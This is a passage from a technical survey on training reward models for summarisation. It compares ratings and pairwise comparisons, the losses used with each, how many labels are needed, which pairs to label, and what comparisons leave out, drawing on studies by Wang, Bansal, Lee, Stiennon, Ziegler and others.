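| Comparisons, loss with a margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with the scaled loss | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The scaled loss is new. Like the margin that Meta used for Llama 2, it takes account of how much better the preferred response is, but it multiplies the loss by that strength instead of subtracting it from the gap:

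$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times. If the model scores such a pair one point apart, the scaled loss is 0.94 and the margin loss is 2.13. At five points apart, the scaled loss falls to 0.02, while the margin loss is still 0.13. The margin therefore keeps pushing the scores apart for longer, and it assumes that one step on the annotators' scale equals one unit of reward. The scaled loss doesn't assume this.

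Regression and the scaled loss scored about the same (93.0 and 92.7). On a test of this size, random variation in the choice of tasks alone gives each score a standard error of roughly half a point. Wang and colleagues conclude that the label format doesn't matter much as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded.

However, the strength of a preference is itself a kind of rating, applied to the difference between two summaries. Without this information, the Bradley–Terry model scored 91.5, which is 1.5 points below regression. Overall, ratings did as well as comparisons with a stated strength, and somewhat better than comparisons that recorded only which summary was preferred.

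RewardBench also tests only whether a model puts two responses in the right order. It gives a regression model no credit for predicting the right level, yet regression did about as well as models trained on exactly this task. Some large differences don't show in the overall score. Plain Bradley–Terry training did best on reasoning, two points ahead of regression, and worst on safety, four points behind it. A benchmark with more reasoning tasks could have reversed the order.

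The best model combined both kinds of label. Wang and colleagues trained it first on helpfulness ratings and then on comparisons with the scaled loss, which raised the overall score to 93.7. They then used a method called ExPO, which moved the model's weights in the direction of the second stage, about one and a half times as far as training had moved them. This raised the score to 94.1, and the model ranked first among more than 140 on the public leaderboard on 1 October 2024.

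Continuing to train the regression model with the plain Bradley–Terry loss gave 92.7, and with the margin loss 93.0, so neither improved on regression alone. It is unclear whether the scaled loss benefited from having two kinds of label or just from having more labels. Training the regression model further on an equally large second set of ratings would test this. Other researchers fit ratings and comparisons together in a single likelihood instead of in two stages.

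The team also trained the same language model on the annotators' written reasons for their preferences. The model read both responses, wrote a justification and named the better one, and it scored 88.1. When trained only to name the better response, it scored 90.0, so the reasons didn't help, at least with fewer than 7,000 pairs and free-form explanations. Both versions did worse than the models that score each response separately.

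### When the winner depends on who asks, and how

Bansal and colleagues extended the experiment to the final responses that people would see. They took 5,200 instructions and used Alpaca-7B, a small open chat model, to generate five responses to each. Human labels would have cost too much at this scale, so they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to produce 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons. They ran each comparison in both orders and counted the pair as a tie if the result changed with the order.

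GPT-3.5 labeled nearly half of the pairs equal, and the pairwise loss can't use those. About 25,000 comparisons remained, so the two reward models were trained on similar numbers of labels. The comparisons cost $600 and the ratings $150.

The researchers used best-of-64 sampling instead of reinforcement learning. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca generated 64 responses, and the researchers kept the one the reward model scored highest. This method needs only the order of the rewards, so it doesn't put a comparison-trained model at a disadvantage.

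Human evaluators then judged the chosen responses against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. Some compared the two responses directly. Others rated responses individually, and the response with the higher rating counted as the winner. The table shows by how many percentage points each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate.

| How people evaluated the responses | Reward learned from ratings | Reward learned from comparisons |
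|---|---|---|
| Comparing | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Rating | +5.0 | +4.3 |

The reward model trained on comparisons did clearly better when people judged summaries by comparing them, but its lead disappeared when people rated them. Bansal and colleagues say that each evaluation format favours the model trained on the same format, but the human ratings don't quite support this. Under ratings, the two models' win rates differed by only 0.7 percentage points, and each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the difference could easily be chance.

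The reversal is clearer with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator. In one follow-up experiment, the researchers replaced the reward model with RoBERTa-Large, a smaller language model. They also turned the ratings into comparisons and trained on those with the pairwise loss, which separates the effect of the labels from that of the loss.

| Training of the reward model | Win rate, GPT-3.5 compares | Win rate, GPT-3.5 rates |
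|---|---|---|
| Ratings, regression loss | 43.9% | 47.7% |
| Ratings turned into comparisons, pairwise loss | 45% | 46% |
| Direct comparisons, pairwise loss | 47.3% | 42.0% |

The first two rows use the same labels with different losses, and their results differ by less than two points. The last two rows use the same loss with different labels, and their results differ by 2.3 points in one column and by 4 in the other, in opposite directions. The format of the question therefore seems to matter more here than the loss.

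GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, so this experiment partly shows that a model trained on one judge's labels scores well with that judge. This can't fully explain the result, because the human evaluators' verdict also changed with the format, and they hadn't supplied any labels.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Summary A is complete but clumsy, and summary B reads well but leaves out a detail. Readers who see one summary at a time check its content and give A a 6 and B a 5. Readers who see both notice the clumsy sentences, and 60% of them choose B. A reward model trained on the ratings will score A higher, and one trained on the comparisons will score B higher. The evaluation will therefore favor the model trained on the same kind of label that the evaluators give.

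Neither group of readers is wrong, so deciding which labels are better would take a measure that doesn't share its format with either kind, such as the number of false statements in a summary, or how well people can answer questions about the article after reading only the summary. Asking more readers in the same two formats won't settle it. Neither of the other two studies had such a measure. Kreutzer and colleagues used a correlation that depends on getting levels right across sentences, which ratings teach a model to do, and RewardBench tests whether a model orders pairs correctly, which comparisons teach it to do.

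### Fitting ratings or fitting their differences

A developer who already has ratings only has to choose whether the reward model learns to predict the ratings themselves or the differences between ratings of the same text. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) cite earlier studies in which pairing improved results in mathematical reasoning and speech quality but gave no consistent gain on Atari games. They then work out when each method should work better.

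In their model, a rating has three parts:

$$s(x,y) = f(x,y) + b(x) + \text{noise}.$$

The first part, $f$, depends on the summary. The second, $b$, is the same for every summary of the text, so training a policy requires only $f$. The value of $b$ could be low for a confusing article that nobody can summarise well, or for a topic that bores the raters. If one person rates all the summaries of a text, their strictness is also part of $b$.

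Suppose there are $n$ texts with $k$ summaries each, which makes $N = nk$ ratings. The first method is ordinary regression. The second minimises

$$L_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{j<l} \big[(r_{ij} - r_{il}) - (s_{ij} - s_{il})\big]^2,$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the rating of the $j$-th summary of text $i$ and $r_{ij}$ is the model's prediction. Subtracting one rating from another removes $b$. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this loss keeps the size of each difference. There is no need to go through all the pairs, either. Taking the prediction errors for each text, subtracting their mean and squaring the result gives the same loss up to a constant factor.

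In a hypothetical example, readers rate four summaries of an easy article and four of a hard one. For both articles, they give a detailed summary one point more than a brief one, but they give each summary of the hard article three points less than an equally detailed summary of the easy one.

| Article | Ratings of brief summaries | Ratings of detailed summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4, 4, 4 | 5 |
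| Hard | 1 | 2, 2, 2 |

Suppose the reward model's only input is whether a summary is brief or detailed. Regression then predicts the average rating of each type, which is 3.25 for brief summaries and 2.75 for detailed ones. The model therefore scores brief summaries higher, although readers prefer detailed ones on both articles. Most of the detailed summaries are of the hard article, whose lower ratings pull down their average. The difference loss compares summaries only within an article, where a detailed one always gets exactly one point more, so a model trained with it correctly scores detailed summaries one point higher.

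More articles of the same two types wouldn't help regression. Lee and colleagues prove, for a case with the same structure, that as the number of texts grows, regression becomes almost certain to select the wrong reward, while the difference loss becomes almost certain to select the right one.

Their general result bounds the error in the predicted differences between summaries of the same text. Suppose the developer chooses among $M$ candidate reward functions, one of which equals $f$. Leaving out constant factors, the bounds are

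$$\text{ratings:}\quad \varepsilon + \left(\frac{F^2 + FR}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right)\log\frac{M}{\delta},$$

$$\text{differences:}\quad \left(\frac{F^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2 + FR}{N}\right)\log\frac{M}{\delta}.$$

Here $F$ is the largest score that any candidate gives, $R$ is the largest possible rating, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and each bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. The term $\varepsilon$ is the best candidate's mean squared error in predicting the true ratings. In the example it is about 1.7, because no model whose only input is the type of a summary can predict the three-point gap between the articles.

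Only the first bound includes the term $\varepsilon$, which doesn't shrink with more data. Subtraction removes it from the second bound by removing the part of the rating that the candidates can't represent. The term $FR$ is in both bounds, but in the second it shrinks with the number of ratings instead of the number of texts. With 500 articles and five summaries each, as in the data of Böhm and colleagues, this makes $FR$ five times smaller in the second bound.

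Both bounds contain $F^2/n$, which depends only on the number of texts. Adding a sixth summary of an old article doesn't reduce this term, because it doesn't show what readers think of a new kind of article.

### What subtraction costs

Subtraction also discards information. Suppose both articles in the example were equally easy, so that $b$ was the same for both. Regression could then use all eight ratings to compare four detailed summaries with four brief ones, and the variance of its estimate would be $0.5\sigma^2$. The difference loss would still compare summaries only within each article, which has three of one type and one of the other. Its variance would be $0.67\sigma^2$, a third higher. If all the summaries of one article were brief and all those of the other were detailed, the difference loss could not be used to estimate the effect of detail.

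Lee and colleagues show that neither method always has the smaller bound when the reward model is a weighted sum of features, like the simplest reward head, and can represent the ratings fully. The difference loss does worse when summaries of the same text rarely differ in a feature that matters. In one of their examples, an output has a certain feature with probability $p$. As $p$ falls, the constant that describes how unevenly the data cover the feature grows like $1/\sqrt{p}$ for differences but stays below 2 for ratings. At $p = 0.01$ the two constants are about 7 and 2. These constants affect only a term that shrinks like $1/N^2$, so the gap between them matters mostly in small datasets.

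A simulation shows both effects. Lee and colleagues generated 200 contexts, which correspond to texts, and eight rated actions for each, which correspond to summaries. They varied the size of $b$ and how often the important feature differed within a context. They measured regret, or how much worse the chosen action is than the best one. When the feature took its rarer value 2% of the time and $b$ was zero, regression had the lower regret, but only by 0.004. When $b$ was twice as large as the useful signal, the difference loss had the lower regret, by 0.25.

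So subtracting unnecessarily did very little harm in this simulation, while failing to subtract could do a lot. But when the feature never differed within a context, the difference loss did far worse, whatever the size of $b$.

A developer who doesn't know which situation applies can mix the two losses and choose the weight by cross-validation. Lee and colleagues did this by holding out whole contexts and measuring how well each mixture predicted differences within them. The chosen mixture performed nearly as well as the better of the two methods wherever the feature varied at all, but it failed where the feature never varied, because the held-out data couldn't reveal the problem either.

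### Experiments with language models

Lee and colleagues also tested the two losses on real text. They took 1,000 prompts from seven datasets, including the TL;DR posts that Stiennon and colleagues had used, and had a small Llama model write 1,000 responses to each. Three existing reward models, rather than people, supplied the ratings. They then trained linear scorers on the Llama model's internal representations of the responses to 800 of the prompts. They tested each scorer on the remaining 200 prompts by having it pick the best of the 1,000 responses.

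The better choice depended on the number of rated responses per prompt, which ranged from 2 to 512. With 64 or more, the difference loss had reliably lower regret for all three reward models, and at 512 it reduced regret by 10%, 13% and 24%. With fewer than 64, it had no consistent advantage.

These results don't transfer easily to human ratings of summaries. The datasets discussed so far have between two and sixteen summaries per text, and no one will ask people to rate 64 summaries of one news article. The labels also came from models that always give the same score to the same response, so they had none of the noise in human ratings. Finally, the scorers were linear, whereas a large reward model that reads the article can learn much of $b$ itself, which leaves less for subtraction to remove.

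A third experiment used a pairwise logistic loss, which is closer to what most developers train with. The researchers trained scorers to guide a language model step by step through competition mathematics problems. Replacing regression with the pairwise loss raised the number of correct answers on 100 problems from 15 to 16 with a linear scorer and from 10 to 13 with a small neural network. The researchers ran each search only once, so these differences are very weak evidence that the pairwise loss is better.

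### A possible explanation for the earlier results

The theory may explain why the pairwise loss did slightly better than regression on the news summaries of Böhm and colleagues. This is an inference, since Lee and colleagues don't discuss that study, but the study seems to fit the theory. The summaries of each article came from different sources, so the model had many differences between summaries of the same article to learn from. A small head on a frozen BERT probably couldn't represent everything that made raters score one article's summaries lower than another's, and Narayanan's results suggest that crowd workers' ratings can depend heavily on the article.

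The same reasoning may help explain why Kreutzer and colleagues got the opposite result. Most of their training data were the nine best translations that a single search found for each sentence. Such translations tend to be nearly identical, so training on pairs of them teaches a model little, while regression can also use the large differences between sentences.

The theorems cover squared differences, but Böhm and colleagues used a logistic loss on wins and losses, so the argument has a gap. Lee and colleagues list the logistic case as an open question. The explanation would be easy to test by retraining the reward model of Böhm and colleagues on the same 2,500 rated summaries, using squared differences instead of the logistic loss. If differences between articles held regression back, this should do as well as the pairwise loss, and might do better, since it also uses the size of each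 difference.

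## How many labels are needed?

Böhm and colleagues learned their reward from 2,500 ratings, and Stiennon and colleagues learned theirs from 64,832 comparisons. The second dataset has about 26 times as many labels as the first, but only about five times as many judgements.

### Counting judgements

The 2,500 ratings used by Böhm and colleagues are averages of 12,500 judgements and yield at most 5,000 overlapping pairs. Each round of cross-validation used only 64% of the data for training, so the correlations in the paper come from models trained on about 8,000 judgements of 1,600 summaries. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgement per comparison, so their numbers of judgements and comparisons are nearly equal.

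*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an earlier OpenAI project, used another unit. Labellers read a text and picked the best of four summaries. Each choice settles three of the six possible pairs, so the largest datasets, with 60,000 choices, contain up to 180,000 pairwise results, which again are not independent. For 5% of the questions, the count includes answers from five people, so the 60,000 choices cover only about 50,000 sets of summaries. The count excludes questions used only to test labellers, which can outnumber the rest on a short project.

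| Study | One judgement | Judgements | Distinct items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Böhm and colleagues | rating of a summary | 12,500 | 2,500 summaries |
| Kreutzer and colleagues | rating of a translation | about 16,000 | 800 translations |
| Kreutzer and colleagues | comparison of translations | about 7,000 | 400 pairs |
| Ziegler and colleagues | best of four summaries | up to 60,000 per dataset | about 50,000 sets |
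| Stiennon and colleagues | comparison of summaries | about 65,000 | nearly as many pairs |
| Wang and colleagues | comparison of chat responses | at least 21,000 | 7,118 pairs |
| Bansal and colleagues | rating by GPT-3.5 | 24,600 | about as many responses |
| Bansal and colleagues | comparison by GPT-3.5 | 46,500 | about as many pairs |

Böhm and colleagues contrast their 2,500 rated summaries with the 287,000 reference summaries that ordinary summarisers train on, and call this a difference of two orders of magnitude. Counted in individual judgements, the difference is a factor of 23. The contrast also leaves out earlier training. The reward model is built on BERT, which had already learned from a very large body of text. Their abstractive summariser has one component that picks sentences and another that rewrites them, and the rewriter had learned from reference summaries by ordinary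 supervised training. Only the sentence picker learned from the new reward, and even its length limit depended on the length of the reference. The claim holds better for their extractive summariser, which needed no references. A few thousand rated summaries can therefore be enough to learn a useful reward, but they don't replace the references from which a summariser learns to write.

### Ratings or comparisons, per label

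Shah and colleagues proved a theorem about how fast the error falls in each format. Suppose there are $d$ items and $n$ labels, spread evenly over the items or over all the pairs. Ratings have noise variance $s^2$ and comparisons have noise variance $t^2$. For the best possible method in the worst case, the mean squared error per item is

$$\text{ratings:}\;\; \frac{d\,s^2}{n}, \qquad\qquad \text{comparisons:}\;\; C\,\frac{d\,t^2}{n}.$$

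The factor $C$ depends on how far apart the items are relative to the noise, but not on $d$ or $n$. Doubling the number of labels halves the error in both formats, so which format is better depends on the relative noise of the two formats, not on the size of the project.

The theorem only places $C$ between two bounds that are very far apart. Even in the most favourable case, when all items are almost equally good, the bounds are 0.0002 and 80. Comparisons are then certain to be better only if their noise has a standard deviation about nine times smaller than that of ratings, and ratings are certain to be better only if comparison noise is about 70 times larger than rating noise. Any realistic case lies between these two thresholds. Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a small sample in each format and measuring the noise before choosing.

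With just two summaries we can work out the factor exactly. Half of $n$ ratings go to each summary, so each average has variance $2s^2/n$, and the estimated gap between the summaries has variance

$$\frac{2s^2}{n} + \frac{2s^2}{n} = \frac{4s^2}{n}.$$

With comparisons, we observe the share of readers who choose the first summary and work back to the gap $g$ through Thurstone's formula, $p = \Phi(g/t)$. If the summaries are nearly equal, the observed share has variance $1/(4n)$. The slope of $p$ at $g = 0$ is $1/(t\sqrt{2\pi})$, and dividing the variance by the square of this slope gives

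$$\frac{1}{4n} \cdot 2\pi t^2 = \frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{t^2}{n} \approx \frac{1.57\,t^2}{n}.$$

Suppose people compare two summaries by forming a separate impression of each, and each impression is as noisy as a rating. Then $t^2 = 2s^2$, and the variance is $3.14s^2/n$ for $n$ comparisons and $4s^2/n$ for $n$ ratings, so comparisons are more precise for the same number of labels. But each comparison requires reading two summaries. If people read $m$ summaries in total, the variance is $6.28s^2/m$ for comparisons and $4s^2/m$ for ratings, so ratings are more precise for the same amount of reading.

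Comparisons are better on that count only if $t^2$ is below about $1.27s^2$, which requires that seeing both summaries together make the judgement itself more precise. In the earlier example, where seeing them together halved the standard deviation, $t^2$ is $0.5s^2$ and comparisons are much better on both counts.

The source text matters too, because it takes much longer to read than a summary. Someone who has read an article and two summaries can give two ratings or one comparison in roughly the same time, so the stricter threshold of 1.27 applies. If every judgement involves a new article, reading articles takes up most of the time in either format, so the count per label is the better guide.

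### Why lopsided pairs teach little

The figure of 1.57 holds only for summaries of nearly equal quality. The next table gives the variance for larger gaps in quality, in units of $s^2/n$, again assuming $t^2 = 2s^2$ and many labels.

| True gap | Readers who choose the better summary | Variance, comparisons | Variance, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.1 | 4 |
| $t$ | 84% | 4.6 | 4 |
| $2t$ | 98% | 15 | 4 |
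| $3t$ | 99.9% | 137 | 4 |

If all 100 readers choose the same summary, the gap between the two summaries could be $3t$ or $10t$. This is also why the upper bound in the theorem gets worse as the items move further apart. Ratings can distinguish gaps of these sizes, at least until the scores reach the end of the scale.

When one summary in a pair is much better than the other, very few labels are needed to establish which one, but the pair adds almost nothing to training once the reward model orders it correctly.

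### What more labels bring

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models for summaries in seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8.

Going from 8,000 to 64,000 labels is three doublings, and it added roughly 3.3 points. If the trend continued, another 3.3 points would take another eightfold increase, to 512,000 comparisons. At these rates, doubling the model's size helps about as much as tripling the number of labels. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because labellers disagree with one another and no model can predict the random part of their choices. There seems to be no equivalent test for ratings of summaries.

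A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee better summaries. Ziegler and colleagues directly compared summaries from policies trained with 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 labels. For each pair of policies, three people judged the summaries of 1,024 texts, and the majority decided which was better.

| Policy trained with 60,000 labels against | Wins on Reddit posts | Wins on news articles |
|---|---|---|
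| policy trained with 30,000 labels | 40% | 62% |
| policy trained with 15,000 labels | 79% | 47% |

On Reddit, doubling the labels from 30,000 to 60,000 apparently made the summaries worse. On news, 15,000 labels did at least as well as 60,000. With 1,024 texts, the random choice of texts accounts for only a point or two, so the erratic pattern more likely comes from the training runs, which vary a lot even with the same data. Ziegler and colleagues also attribute the pattern to noise. They see significant returns up to 60,000 labels in the ROUGE scores on both datasets, but their numbers support this only for Reddit, where average ROUGE rises from 10.1 to 11.0 and then 11.2. On news, the policy trained with 15,000 labels has the highest average, 29.6, compared with 28.7 for the policy trained with 60,000.

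"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" needed far fewer labels for its simpler tasks than for summarisation. To make a language model continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, 5,000 human choices worked as well as 20,000. Cheerfulness is easy to recognise and the language model already represents it well, whereas a good summary involves several qualities that readers have to weigh against each other.

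The number of labels probably wasn't the main limit on the quality of the summaries. Two researchers picked the same Reddit summary out of four 61% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only 38% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. (These figures are from the appendix; the main text gives 46% for researchers and labellers.) The trained policies mostly copied whole sentences, which the labellers liked and the researchers didn't. More labels from the same people would have taught the reward model the same preference more precisely.

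### A square root of a logarithm

A recent theory gives a reason to expect small returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much the true reward can rise when a policy learns from $M$ comparisons and may move at most a KL divergence of $K$ away from the starting model. In their model, the qualities of the possible outputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any given output is a suitable answer to a prompt with probability $p$. They prove that the gain over the starting model is at most

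$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ outputs. The comparisons give no information about the other outputs, which are average in expectation, so the policy can do no better than choose the best suitable output among those $2M$. The best of $N$ normal draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. Aouad and colleagues construct a set of comparisons that achieves this rate up to a constant factor, even with noisy labels.

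The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. With $p = 1$, increasing the number of comparisons from 8,000 to 64,000 raises the bound by about 10%, and increasing it to 512,000 raises the bound by another 9%. Because the bound is the smaller of the two terms, more labels help only if the policy can change enough.

The assumption that qualities are independent is unrealistic, because a real reward model can apply what it learns from one summary to another. The formula still fits experiments with real language models. In these experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human labellers, and much smaller models learned from up to 300,000 of its comparisons on 1,000 chat prompts. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the true reward and fitted clearly better than linear or square-root growth. Using labels from a model makes the result cleaner but less relevant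 to people, who differ in what they prefer.

### New summaries or repeated judgements

For a fixed number of judgements, labelling new summaries usually teaches a reward model more than labelling the same ones again. Suppose we want to learn how much readers value some feature, such as coverage. Each summary's quality also varies for reasons the model can't capture, with variance $v$. If we collect $J$ judgements in total and $r$ for each summary, we have $J/r$ summaries, and the variance of our estimate is proportional to

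$$\frac{v + s^2/r}{J/r} = \frac{rv + s^2}{J}.$$

This is smallest at $r = 1$. If $v$ and $s^2$ are equal, collecting five ratings per summary takes three times as many judgements as collecting one to reach the same precision. By this argument, the 12,500 judgements behind the news ratings would have trained a better reward if they had covered 12,500 different summaries, although they were collected to evaluate metrics rather than for training.

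Stiennon and colleagues mostly collected one label per comparison. Taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but it tripled the cost. They also kept comparisons in which the labeller had little confidence. The reward model learned less from these than from confident ones, but leaving them out made it worse. Leaving out labels from the labellers who agreed least with others didn't help either.

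Some items still need labels from more than one person, so that researchers can measure how far labellers agree and, with ratings, tell whether low scores come from a strict rater or a poor batch of summaries. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10% to 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool. Repeat labels are also worth the money in a test set, where a wrong label can make a good model look bad.

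### How many summaries per text, and which pairs

Showing a reader several summaries of one text reduces the reading time per comparison. Suppose a text takes three minutes to read and a summary takes 20 seconds. Reading a new text and comparing two summaries of it then takes 220 seconds. Picking the best of four takes 260 seconds and gives three comparisons, between the best summary and each of the others, at about 87 seconds each. Ziegler and colleagues showed four summaries at a time for this reason.

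The saving is limited because all three pairs concern the same text, and the bounds of Lee and colleagues contain a term that only more texts can reduce. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* extends the theory to choices among more than two items and finds that the error still falls in proportion to the number of labels, so larger sets can improve only the constant factor. Choosing among many summaries is also harder, and the paper cites a recommendation from psychology to show people at most seven options.

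If a text has many summaries, the number of labels needed also depends on which summaries people compare. Suppose people make $n$ comparisons among ten summaries of similar quality, and let $u$ be the variance of the gap between two summaries when it is estimated from a single comparison.

| Which pairs people compare | Variance of the gap between two summaries |
|---|---|
| Each summary with the next, in a chain | $81u/n$ for the two ends |
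| Nine summaries with the same tenth one | $18u/n$ for any two of the nine |
| All 45 pairs | $9u/n$ for any two |

If ten items are compared in a chain, each with the next, the errors of all nine comparisons add up between the two ends. Comparing every item with one common anchor avoids this. So does a well-mixed selection of pairs, which works about as well as comparing all 45. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* tested several layouts with 140 crowd workers, who compared circles, ages and distances. Comparing all pairs generally gave the smallest error and the chain the largest.

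A reference summary can serve as the anchor. About 44% of the comparisons in Stiennon and colleagues' training data have a reference on one side. They didn't plan this mix and say they chose whichever policies seemed best at the time. Their four successive reward models used about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700 comparisons. Nearly half of the last batch, some 8,700 comparisons, paired two summaries from the same reinforcement-trained policy. Such pairs are hard to judge, but they cover the kind of text the next policy will produce.

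Ziegler and colleagues tested the value of such fresh labels. They trained one policy with a reward model that kept learning from labels on the policy's current summaries, and another with a reward model that learned only from labels on the original language model's summaries. With 60,000 labels each, the policy with fresh labels won on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. This result is suggestive at best, because their training runs vary so much. Collecting labels during training was also difficult, since any bug stopped the whole system and bad labellers did damage before anyone noticed. They recommended collecting labels in batches between training runs, and Stiennon and colleagues did so.

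### Easy pairs and hard pairs

In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested whether labellers' agreement on a pair affects how much a reward model learns from that pair. From the Reddit comparisons that had more than one label, they drew four sets of 2,000: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a range of agreement levels, and one chosen at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons.

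The model trained on a range of agreement levels was the most accurate, and the one trained on low agreement was clearly the worst. They also correlated the models' scores with the expert ratings in SummEval:

| Training pairs | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
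| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Here the random sample has the highest average correlation, 0.63, against 0.57 for both the high-agreement and the mixed set. Correlations this high were probably calculated across the 16 summarisers rather than across single summaries, which would make the differences noisy. The random set also closely resembled the mixed one because few comparisons had repeated labels. Gooding and Mansoor then trained small summarisers on the rewards, but evaluated them only with ROUGE. These results suggest that a set containing only near-ties is bad, but they don't show that deliberate mixing is better than random sampling.

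The poor result for near-ties may seem odd, since comparisons are most precise when the summaries are nearly equal. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a formula that helps to explain it. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, one comparison contributes the information

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reader chooses the first summary and $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the two lists of features. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.01 for a 99-to-1 pair.

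Suppose readers value coverage and clarity equally. They might then judge two summaries nearly equal when one has a unit more coverage and the other a unit more clarity. From many such pairs, a model learns that the two weights are equal. But weights of 1 and 1 fit these data no better than 0 and 0, or −1 and −1, which would favour the worst summaries. To learn that coverage and clarity are good, the model also needs pairs in which one summary is better overall. Those pairs alone would teach it little about how to trade one quality against the other.

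### Letting the model choose the pairs

Active selection uses the current reward model to decide which pairs people should label next. One family of methods in the *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* survey adds up the information matrices of the pairs in each candidate batch and picks the batch whose sum has the largest determinant. This favours pairs whose feature differences cover many directions. Another family picks the pairs whose gap in reward is most uncertain under the current model. A good pair has very different features and an outcome that is hard to predict. The outcome is also hard to predict for two almost identical summaries, but labelling them adds almost no information because their features barely differ.

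Some methods choose the labeller as well as the pair. If labellers differ in reliability, a careful one provides more information on close pairs, where careless labellers mostly add noise. The calculations for choosing pairs and labellers usually treat the features as fixed and the model as locally linear. But training a large reward model also changes its features, and according to the survey, researchers haven't fully studied how good the approximation is. It would therefore be premature to plan a summarisation budget around a specific saving from active selection.

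### Smaller sets, better models and AI labels

Wang and colleagues trained a leaderboard-topping reward model on 7,118 pairs and ratings of the same responses, which suggests that a few thousand careful labels can now be enough. Their starting model had 70 billion parameters, which probably helped a lot. At the rates Stiennon and colleagues measured, using a ninth of the labels lowers accuracy by about 3.5 points, and using a model ten times larger raises it by about 6. This is only a rough check, because it extrapolates well beyond the models they tested and to a different task.

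Adding labels carelessly can also fail at a much larger scale. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports training a separate reward model on each of nearly all the popular open preference datasets, and another on all of them combined. None did as well as a model trained on the paper's own curated mixture. This is evidence for selecting and checking labels, though not necessarily for using few of them.

A reward model can benefit from training on cheap labels before expensive ones. *WorldPM* (2025) describes reward models of up to 72 billion parameters trained on 15 million preferences from public forums. With more data, the models got steadily better at spotting deceptive answers but showed no clear trend on subjective preferences. Starting from these models also improved results when training on human preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 samples, with gains above 5% on many subtasks.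 For summaries, forum data might help more with detecting false statements than with matching a particular group's taste in style or length.

Pre-training hasn't made large human datasets obsolete. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a pre-trained reward model for which company staff still ranked three outputs for each of 150,000 prompts. These rankings yield up to 450,000 pairs, about seven times as many as Stiennon and colleagues had.

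AI models are the cheapest source of large numbers of labels. GPT-3.5 cost Bansal and colleagues about 0.6 cents per rating and 1.3 cents per comparison, or 2.4 cents per comparison that didn't end in a tie. Shah and colleagues paid people 20 cents per task of 25 circles, or 0.8 cents per circle. Judging a summary properly takes far longer. Stiennon and colleagues report thousands of labeller hours for their training set. If that means 2,000 to 5,000 hours, each comparison took two to five minutes and, at an assumed wage of $15 an hour, cost roughly 50 cents to $1.20, not counting the researchers' time.

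Collecting more AI labels, however cheap they are, doesn't correct errors that the labels share. Suppose human labellers and an AI judge each choose the worse summary a quarter of the time. If the human errors are random, they cancel out over many labels. But if the judge always errs on the same kind of pair, say by overlooking a certain type of false statement, the reward model will learn to overlook it too, even with a million labels. Gooding and Mansoor suggest generating pairs with an obvious difference, for instance by making one summary ungrammatical, labelling those automatically, and saving human judgement for the close calls.

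## What do comparisons leave out, and can ratings supply it?

Comparisons don't determine the overall level of a text's scores, but training a summariser doesn't require it. They also don't record how much each choice matters, though that can change which summariser is best. A choice counts as one win whether the reader preferred the summary because it corrects a wrong drug dose or because it avoids a clumsy phrase.

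### Trading one text against another

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method that uses only choices between outputs for the same text can always find the model its developer would prefer. Their theorem covers language models in general, including summarisers. Suppose a developer has to pick summariser A or B, whose outputs differ on three articles. The table shows how much two developers would value getting the better summary of each article instead of the worse one.

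| Article | Better summary | Value to developer 1 | Value to developer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug recall | A, which corrects a false dose | 10 | 1 |
| Football match | B, which has better style | 1 | 1 |
| Council meeting | B, which has better style | 1 | 1 |

The developers agree about which summary of each article is better, so they would answer every comparison identically. But developer 1 prefers summariser A overall (10 against 2), and developer 2 prefers summariser B (2 against 1). A training method that uses only their answers gets the same data from both, so it has to return the same summariser to both, and that summariser will be the wrong choice for one of them.

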